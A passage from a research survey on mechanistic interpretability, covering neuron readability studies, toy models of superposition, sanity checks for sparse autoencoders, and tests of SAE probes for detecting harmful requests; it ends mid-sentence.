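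Larger networks might have more readable neurons, because with more neurons available, each one can do fewer jobs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet images, and others had first trained on 400 million from the web. They chose 84 units from each network at random instead of picking promising ones.

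More than 1,900 online workers took part. For each unit, a worker saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The worker was then asked which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks.

Workers were right about 80% of the time on every network when the examples were real photographs. The size of the network and of its training set made no practical difference, and the newest designs scored slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the network Olah and colleagues had studied. Scores were lower with artificial images optimised to activate the unit, on all seven networks tested this way. Zimmermann and colleagues left out the two vision transformers, a newer design, because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.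 Researchers had developed the image-making technique mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues had to design a procedure to choose its settings for the other networks.

The 80% figure came from an easy test in which the two new pictures were also among the strongest and weakest for that unit in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, a ResNet-50 and a version trained on web pictures, the researchers made the test harder by taking the new pictures from the 99th percentile of the unit's values instead of the very end. They left the example pictures unchanged. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with artificial examples it was close to chance. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to interpret in the first test were not necessarily easy to interpret in the harder ones.

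This drop seems to be a fair result. The distribution of activation values had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which suggests that the strongest pictures did not form a separate group that activated the unit for a different reason. The workers had understood the most extreme pictures and little else about the unit. As with BERT, the network was the same in the test that went well and the one that went badly.

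### Neurons that hold up

Some groups of neurons seem to have stable meanings, such as next-token neurons, which are each tied to predicting one particular token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that these neurons may escape the illusion found in BERT, since their link to the predicted token should hold in any context. Its prompts came from at least two of the sources in the Pile, a large, varied text collection. But the study covered only prompts that activated each neuron near its maximum, so the neurons may have other uses at lower activations.

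Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in GPT-2 small without collecting top examples. The method approximates what part of the model's first layer computes as a simple summary of the surrounding text, then uses the model's weights and one sample text to find the neurons. Because the evidence comes mostly from the weights, it depends much less on which sentences are in a dataset.

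Another approach is to treat a neuron as having several meanings and try to list them. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks down the inputs that activate a neuron into simple conditions and groups those conditions by meaning. One neuron might have separate entries for causal language and for prepositions. The method has been tried on models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

The most substantial recent case for neurons does not depend on labels. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, and Stanford University looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and asked how many neurons a circuit needs. Many researchers had turned to SAEs because they believed neuron circuits would be too large to study.

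Their main task was subject–verb agreement, for example preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

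A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone behaves like the full model. The reverse test, which averages only the neurons in the circuit, measures completeness. Completeness should be close to 0, since otherwise the circuit has left out something that the model can use instead.

Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE directions. The MLP in each layer expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, transforms each number separately and then compresses the list. Earlier comparisons had used the compressed output. Arora and colleagues used the longer list, whose entries are the neurons, and needed about a hundred times fewer units. They also switched from integrated gradients to RelP for ranking units by importance. RelP holds the network's non-linear steps fixed for each input and needs one backward pass instead of ten. Together, these changes gave circuits of about 200 neurons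 that were nearly perfect on both measures and roughly as small as circuits built from SAE directions.

The researchers found similar results in two Gemma 2 models. They also traced how Llama answers questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing their values changed the answer.

This result shows that researchers had rejected neurons partly because they were measuring the wrong quantities, but it does not support the claim that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron can matter for verb agreement and also respond to something unrelated in other text, and neither measure would detect that. The agreement task is also a small setting, since it uses short sentences built from four templates, although the model is not small.

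The distinction between the two lists of numbers may also matter for BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their neurons from the output of the final layer, but Arora and colleagues suspect that individual numbers are special only where the network transforms each one separately. If so, it is less surprising that neurons in BERT were no more readable than random directions. But this cannot fully explain the poor results elsewhere, because Bills and colleagues surveyed neurons inside the MLPs and still found that most had no good short description.

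### Selection or size

The wider claim weakened mainly because researchers moved from selected examples to full coverage. BERT's size stayed the same, but its neurons appeared to change meaning when the sentences changed. In the vision study, neurons were almost equally readable across a 13-fold range of network sizes, but became much less readable when judged on slightly less extreme pictures. Researchers could have found both problems in the original networks by looking beyond the top-ranked examples or trying a second dataset.

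Size probably did make neurons in language models harder to explain, given how far the scores of Bills and colleagues fell. But their experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of depth, and a score based on the passages that activate a neuron most is a poor way to compare models. Testing every neuron also costs more in larger models. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000, and GPT-2 XL has more than 40 times as many neurons.

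## Toy models of superposition compared with real activations

Most of the neurons in those surveys had no single clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The best-known demonstration that this can happen comes from a toy model, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the same assumptions about what an activation is made of. Several of those assumptions hold in the toy model because the experimenters built them in, but are doubtful or false in language models.

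### A network forced to compress

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze many features into a few dimensions and get them back. They made artificial inputs x containing n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses x into an activation h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild x with the same matrix W:

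h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network stores feature i in the direction Wᵢ, the i-th column of W, and b is a list of constants that training also adjusts. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is keep the m most important features and drop the others. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on the features' sparsity, or how rarely they are active. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

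To see why sparsity helps, suppose that only feature i is active. The network's output for another feature j is then ReLU((Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ). If the two directions point away from each other, Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, and with bⱼ at zero or below, the ReLU sets this output to zero, as it should be. This kind of overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is active at a time.

### Three features in two dimensions

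The smallest clear example has three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each direction has length 1, and any two of them have an inner product of −½. With b set to zero, the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand:

| Input x | Wᵀh, before the ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
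| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. If two features are active at 1, it outputs 0.5 for each. If one of the two is much weaker, the output for that one is 0, and if all three features are equally active, all three outputs are 0.

Some of this loss is irreversible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to store amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red of (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink of (1, ⅔, ⅔) produce the same activation, so the original colour can't be identified from the activation alone. The ambiguity goes away if at most two of the three features can be active at once.

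Sparsity makes such collisions rare when features are active independently. If each feature is active 5% of the time, then when the first is active, at least one of the other two is also active about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). If each is active half the time, the figure is 75%. But if the first two features always occur together, the first never appears alone, so its reading is always wrong, even if each feature is still active only 5% of the time.

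A trained network can adapt to such patterns. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always occur together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles, so that they did not interfere. Three pairs did not fit this way, so the networks put the members of each pair side by side. When the features were active more often, the networks merged each pair into a single direction, storing the sum of the two features and losing the difference. Features that never occurred together got opposite directions. Networks therefore learn the regular triangles and pentagons when their features are independent and alike.

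### The assumptions about features

The independence assumption does not hold for real text. A passage about a trial is likely to mention a judge, a lawyer and a verdict, and a sentence in German is unlikely to contain French grammar. Elhage and colleagues say that many real features are correlated or anti-correlated, and that accounting for this seems essential to understanding superposition in the real world. It is hard to say how strong the correlations are in any particular language model, because measuring them directly would require a list of the model's true features.

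The toy model also gives each feature exactly one direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models store the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. A day's position on the circle carries information that a list of seven separate directions leaves out, such as that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite this work and later studies as evidence that interpretable features can have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, but add that looking for sparse combinations of directions can still reveal the local structure of such shapes.

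In most of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same frequency. In one exception, they took five features arranged in a pentagon and made one rarer than the rest. The other four moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and store the other four as two pairs of opposite directions.

Real features probably differ in frequency by far more than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public profile, including several of their own group, who presumably account for fewer than one token in a million. Other researchers describe real frequencies as long-tailed, with a few common features and a great many rare ones. The usual evidence is how often SAE directions activate, and those directions may not be the model's own features.

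In a toy model, the experimenter also knows how many features there are. On a language model, researchers have to choose the dictionary size and the number of directions that may be active at once without a correct value to compare against. A wrong choice can make an SAE miss most of the true directions, as happened in the synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues when the SAE was allowed too many active directions.

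### From the toy to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that do not use it, find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. SAEs take the second approach. They fit a sum of directions to each activation, and this sum has the same form as the toy model's equation h = Wx.

An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding a constant and applying a ReLU or something similar, just as the toy network does when it reads its features back. But the toy network learned from the true x, while an SAE is given only h and has to find W and x together, which is much harder. Elhage and colleagues warned that the number of features would be unknown and that, for a large language model, the calculation could involve a table of millions of neurons by billions of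 tokens. They also noted that training doesn't reward the original network for making its features easy to separate.

Researchers had reason to treat good reconstruction as evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had learned the right directions. An SAE can use only a few directions for each activation, so the wrong ones should reconstruct it badly. Testing this requires data for which the right directions are known.

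### Recovering 3,200 known directions

Earlier synthetic tests of SAEs typically used about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs on language models often have 32 or more directions per dimension. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) matches the higher ratio by drawing 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum of about 20 of these directions, with coefficients that vary moderately around 1. In one version, every feature is active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities are long-tailed, from about 1 in 16 for the most common features to about 1 in 300,000 for the rarest.

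The experiment used four types of SAE trained on these activations. TopK keeps the K largest coefficients for every input, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each direction its own learned threshold, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Each SAE had the correct settings (3,200 directions and a target of 20 active), which nobody knows for a language model.

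Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance:

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Recovery was measured by the cosine of the angle between each true direction and the closest SAE direction, which is 1 if the two coincide and close to 0 for two random directions.

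When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions, and the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, although these SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would normally take as a fairly good result. With long-tailed frequencies, all four types explained about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

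Feature frequencies largely explain the long-tailed result. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so an SAE can ignore the rarest half with almost no loss in reconstruction. This does not explain the failures when all features were equally frequent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better with equal frequencies because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

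The synthetic test is harder in one respect than the problem SAEs are supposed to solve, because it has fewer dimensions relative to the number needed to recover the features. Recovering k active features out of n takes on the order of k·ln(n/k) dimensions, according to a standard result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) use this quantity in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* to mark where recovery becomes possible. The synthetic test has 20 active features out of 3,200, so the quantity is about 101, and 100 dimensions are available. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues later trained on Gemma-2-2B have 160 active directions out of 73,728, so it is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. The comparison is rough, because the rule omits a constant and nobody knows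 how many features Gemma has. The synthetic task was also solvable when the features had equal frequencies, since TopK solved it.

Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average cosine between each true direction and the closest learned one of 0.64 when it used 20 directions at a time and 0.83 when it used 100. The other types scored between 0.31 and 0.50 while explaining 77% to 89% of the variance.

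### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

On real activations, the true directions are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used a null baseline. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and kept the SAE intact, whereas this experiment kept the language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into coefficients, and a decoder, which holds the directions. They trained three restricted versions:

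- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each SAE, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, probing and editing. For interpretability, they used the same kind of description score as Heap and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini writing and testing the descriptions. For probing, a simple classifier used the single most informative coefficient to detect a property such as the topic of a news story. For editing, they changed coefficients to alter one fact about a subject and checked whether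 other facts stayed the same. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

The paper's headline comparison puts the restricted SAEs close behind the ordinary ones, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and slightly ahead for editing, at 0.73 against 0.72. These figures come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one type of SAE, and they take the best restricted version for each measure separately. No single version did well on everything:

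| BatchTopK SAE, Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's good probing score is less surprising given that probing uses only the coefficients, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was fully trained in this version.

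The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can move partway toward features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction, but an SAE direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so these scores do not depend on the SAE finding exact directions.

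The paper's significance tests also favour the trained SAEs more than its summary does. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds, on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. The paper reports that the gap was not significant in roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but by these counts it was not significant in 19 of 60, nearly a third. With only three seeds, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. The interpretability scores come from a single run and were not tested for significance.

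Editing was a poor test outside that one layer of Gemma. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on Llama-3-8B and on the later Gemma layer. The restricted SAEs came close to them there mainly because the trained ones did little better than no edit. On Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but still scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version.

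The strongest evidence against the usual measures comes from only one layer, so it is narrower than the headline claim. On that layer, SAEs whose directions could move only partway from their random starting values scored nearly as well on interpretability and editing as unrestricted ones. As the paper concludes, passing these tests does not show that an SAE has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and explicitly say it is not a verdict against SAEs.

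Their experiments do not support their conclusion that TopK's advantage in recovering features was an artefact of the simplified setting. TopK did far better than the other types on the synthetic data, but on Gemma its restricted versions were again competitive with the trained one. The measures used on Gemma cannot detect whether an SAE has found the right directions, so they would give the same result even if TopK had found them. Whether its success carries over to Gemma remains unknown.

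### Absorption and random seeds

Other problems with SAEs can be traced to assumptions in the toy model. Some features occur only when a broader feature does. A token that refers to Paris also refers to a city, so a network might store it as the sum of a city direction and a Paris direction. An SAE can represent the token with two coefficients, or it can learn a single direction that combines both and use one coefficient. Training favors using fewer coefficients, so the SAE tends to learn the single direction. The direction that people label "city" then activates for most cities but not for Paris.

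Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It misleads anyone who reads the label as a complete rule, because the exceptions depend on which cities have their own direction. In the toy model, where features are independent, the SAE would gain nothing by combining two directions this way.

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features, which is another sign that an SAE's directions may not be the network's own. If each SAE had recovered the complete set of true directions, they would all agree. Some disagreement could be harmless, since a model may have far more features than an SAE has room for, and each run could find a different part of the set. But an analyst with one SAE cannot tell which of its directions another run would also have found. To explain why an SAE can reconstruct activations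 well without recovering the true features, Korznikov and colleagues cite older mathematical work showing that finding the directions behind sparse data is computationally intractable in general and that several answers can fit equally well. This could also be why different starting points lead to different features. Locatello and colleagues had proved a similar result for disentangled representations.

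### A toy that did not do what it was built to do

Elhage and colleagues' model stores features and reads them back. To test whether a network can also compute with features in superposition, they trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Its neurons responded to more features as the features became rarer. They left open whether this task is representative of what networks do.

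Researchers also build toy models to test other methods against a known answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the original toy model to test a technique for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms. The right answer there should be one mechanism per feature, each containing one column of W. In 2025, Braun and colleagues designed a harder test, called compressed computation, in which a layer of 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. This seemed to require superposition because there were twice as many calculations as neurons.

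*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) recounts how Bhagat and colleagues found that the network was doing something simpler. A residual connection, which passes the input around the layer, had in effect changed the target so that each output included a small mixture of the other inputs. The network could use this mixture to beat the obvious strategy of handling half the features and ignoring the rest. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the connection, the network went back to that strategy.

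Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained a different solution by training on the average fourth power of the error instead of the average squared error. The fourth power penalises a few large mistakes more heavily, which makes neglecting half the features a poor strategy. The network then handled all 100 features about equally well, with a fourth-power error about 28 times lower than that of a network that handles half the features and neglects the rest. Each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to that other feature in every case they tried. They describe this as "likely" computation in superposition.

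Toy models are supposed to guarantee a known right answer, but the original one did not. A method that reported superposition in it would have scored well even though there was none. The revised version shows that the answer can depend on the error measure used in training, and developers normally train language models with neither of the two measures tried here.

### Theory with weaker assumptions

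Theorists have begun to relax the toy model's assumptions one at a time. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) study the same model with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at once, and vary the width m. In narrow networks, some features have vectors of almost zero length, even when all features are equally frequent. As the width grows, more features are represented, until all of them are. The width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. The same expression appears in compressed sensing.

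When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies unequal, the most common features got directions first, and the network had to be wider to represent them all. Korznikov and colleagues, however, gave every feature in their synthetic data a full-length direction, no matter how rare it was. A real network of limited width might never have stored the rarest features, and an SAE that missed them would describe that network accurately. Even so, a recovery rate of 7–9% would still be too low, because the features outside the most common 8% account for nearly half of all activity.

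Ivanitskiy and colleagues examine what changes when features are not active independently. They simplify the problem by letting each feature be either 0 or 1 and asking only whether ReLU(WᵀWx + b) shows which features are active. If the n features are active independently and have suitable directions in d dimensions, the active ones can be identified with high probability when their number is small compared with d/log n. If identification must work for every combination of active features, the limit falls to the order of √d.

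One of their examples shows where the lower limit comes from. They store 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an inner product of 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair of directions. With k features active, an inactive feature can get a false reading as high as k/7, and an active feature's reading can fall to 1 − (k−1)/7. For k = 3 these are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them separates active from inactive features. For k = 4 both are 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. Many combinations cause less interference, and they show one with six active features that the network recovers correctly.

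If 73,728 feature directions could be spread that evenly in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the same formula would guarantee recovery for any 24 active features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on that model with 80 to 320 active directions. With that many active, recovery by a simple threshold would require that the features be nearly independent, or that the network had arranged them so that common combinations do not interfere, as the toy networks did with correlated pairs. Guo and colleagues assume independent features, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume known directions, so neither result covers the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

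### What the toy model predicted correctly

Elhage and colleagues claimed less for their model than later work sometimes assumed. They expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to occur in real networks, but they were much less confident that the geometry and training dynamics would.

"Toy Models of Superposition" lists observations of real networks that its model reproduces as evidence that those networks use superposition. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning. The image classifier InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably more specific and therefore rarer. The toy model also produces more polysemantic neurons as features become rarer. But researchers had made these observations before the toy model was built, so the agreement shows that superposition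 can account for them and is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Later evidence is more useful. In some of the toy networks, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture. In a study by Zimmermann and colleagues, published the following year, people were good at predicting which images would activate a neuron most strongly, but much worse with slightly less extreme images. This is what we would expect from the toy networks, though there are other possible explanations.

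Liu and colleagues also show that two networks storing the same features along different directions will look dissimilar when their activations are compared directly. For random directions, two common similarity scores fall to about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks storing the same 3,200 features in 100 dimensions would score about 0.03, where identical representations score 1. In simulations, the similarity returned once an SAE had recovered the features. Liu and colleagues also report that SAE coefficients from pretrained vision and language models agree better across models than raw activations do, as superposition predicts. Since SAEs also pick up structure already in the input, as the experiments on untrained networks showed, some of this agreement may come from the shared data.

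In their toy model, superposition also reduced robustness, because an attacker could disturb one feature by changing others whose directions overlapped with it. As superposition formed, vulnerability to small adversarial changes more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

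The basic results are reliable for the toy model itself. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced some of them. The Redwood group also found that the boundary between storing a feature separately and storing it in superposition looked quite different when they changed the activation function. Elhage and colleagues called the regular shapes "too elegant to be true" and suspected that they were at least partly specific to the toy model.

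## Practical tasks, human users and simple baselines

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features against which to check an interpretability method. They can instead test the method on a practical task, such as spotting harmful requests, and compare it with the simplest tool for that task. Several methods that run on large models have added little in such comparisons.

### From one layer to GPT-4

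Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reached large models quickly. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. Raising its coefficient made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4.

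Gao and colleagues also replaced the activations at one place in GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstructions, and the model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. That is a large loss, but we can't tell from it whether the reconstructions left out anything an analyst would want to know.

Meanwhile, researchers designed new kinds of SAE and compared them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which let people outside the large companies test SAEs on models with billions of parameters.

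### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical task. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT, a 9-billion-parameter chat model. They expected SAEs to help most on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few readable SAE coefficients should be less able to do this.

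They made the OOD prompts differ from the training prompts in several ways:

| | Training prompts | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), harmless requests that look harmful, and an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of odd characters found by an automated search | Two others |
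| Harmless rewordings | Count the words in the text; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
| Number of prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

A jailbreak is wording designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The harmless rewordings keep the alarming text but change the task, so a classifier that only looks for alarming words will misclassify them.

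The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts from the same sources, and 0.999 on the OOD prompts. The best single SAE coefficient did much worse and did not fit even the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 SAE coefficients fit the training prompts and were almost perfect on new prompts from the same sources, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the OOD prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the SAE probes would do better than the linear probe on the OOD prompts.

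The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they had not been trained on real conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore continued training them on chat data, and also trained new ones from scratch on chats. Both approaches helped about equally, but the continued training closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Compared with a probe on the activation itself, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on OOD prompts. The OOD gap was 0.039 after they trained the SAE on chats. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for OOD prompts.

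The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage. The linear probe was so close to perfect that SAEs could not have done better, and an SAE had helped clean the probe's training data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE directions that best separated the two training sources seemed to respond to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless source contained questions. They removed such differences in format before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned to rely on them and done worse on OOD prompts.

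Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes fell short, but they suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. The SAE may lack some of the necessary directions, or may have learned them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so limiting a probe to a few coefficients would not keep it from relying on the accidental ones.

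The test and similar results from other groups led the team to reduce its work on SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

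For each dataset, they ranked the SAE's coefficients by how much their averages differed between the two classes:

|average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|

They kept the 16 or 128 coefficients with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. The alternatives applied logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) or a small MLP to the ordinary activation. Each method had ten choices of settings.

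If researchers try many SAEs and settings and pick the winner by its test score, some SAE probe will win by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score on each dataset and only then measured its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two test scores.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the simulated researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit here, because with plenty of good data there is little for readable coefficients to add. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

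| Difficulty | How they created it | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with changed test examples, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures | Often worse than logistic regression |

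In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE direction had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, and its automatic description, mentions of living rooms, fitted the task. On sentences translated into French, its AUROC was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the direction responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The description was correct for English text but did not show that the direction could miss the phrase in other languages, much as the labels of BERT's neurons had depended on which sentences people looked at. Some SAE directions are less narrow, such as the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded in several languages.

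SAEs seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one direction responded to ungrammatical text, and its output often didn't match the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another direction led them to find that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But ordinary logistic regression exposed both faults too. Its predictions differed from the doubtful CoLA labels, and when they ran the classifier for AI writing on millions of tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

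The CoLA direction had one advantage over logistic regression. On the sentences with wrong labels, it agreed with the corrected labels more often, probably because a classifier with a single coefficient has little room to learn the labelling mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to find this kind of benefit. Over the whole test set, however, the two classifiers were about equally accurate.

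An earlier result in favour of SAEs came from Bricken and colleagues, who in 2024 found a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Their SAE probes used each coefficient's largest value over all the tokens in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the best alternative 2.2% of the time. Probes that used the largest values beat last-token alternatives 19.6% of the time. But those alternatives had no access to the earlier tokens, so the comparison was unfair. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore added a baseline that also reads the whole prompt:

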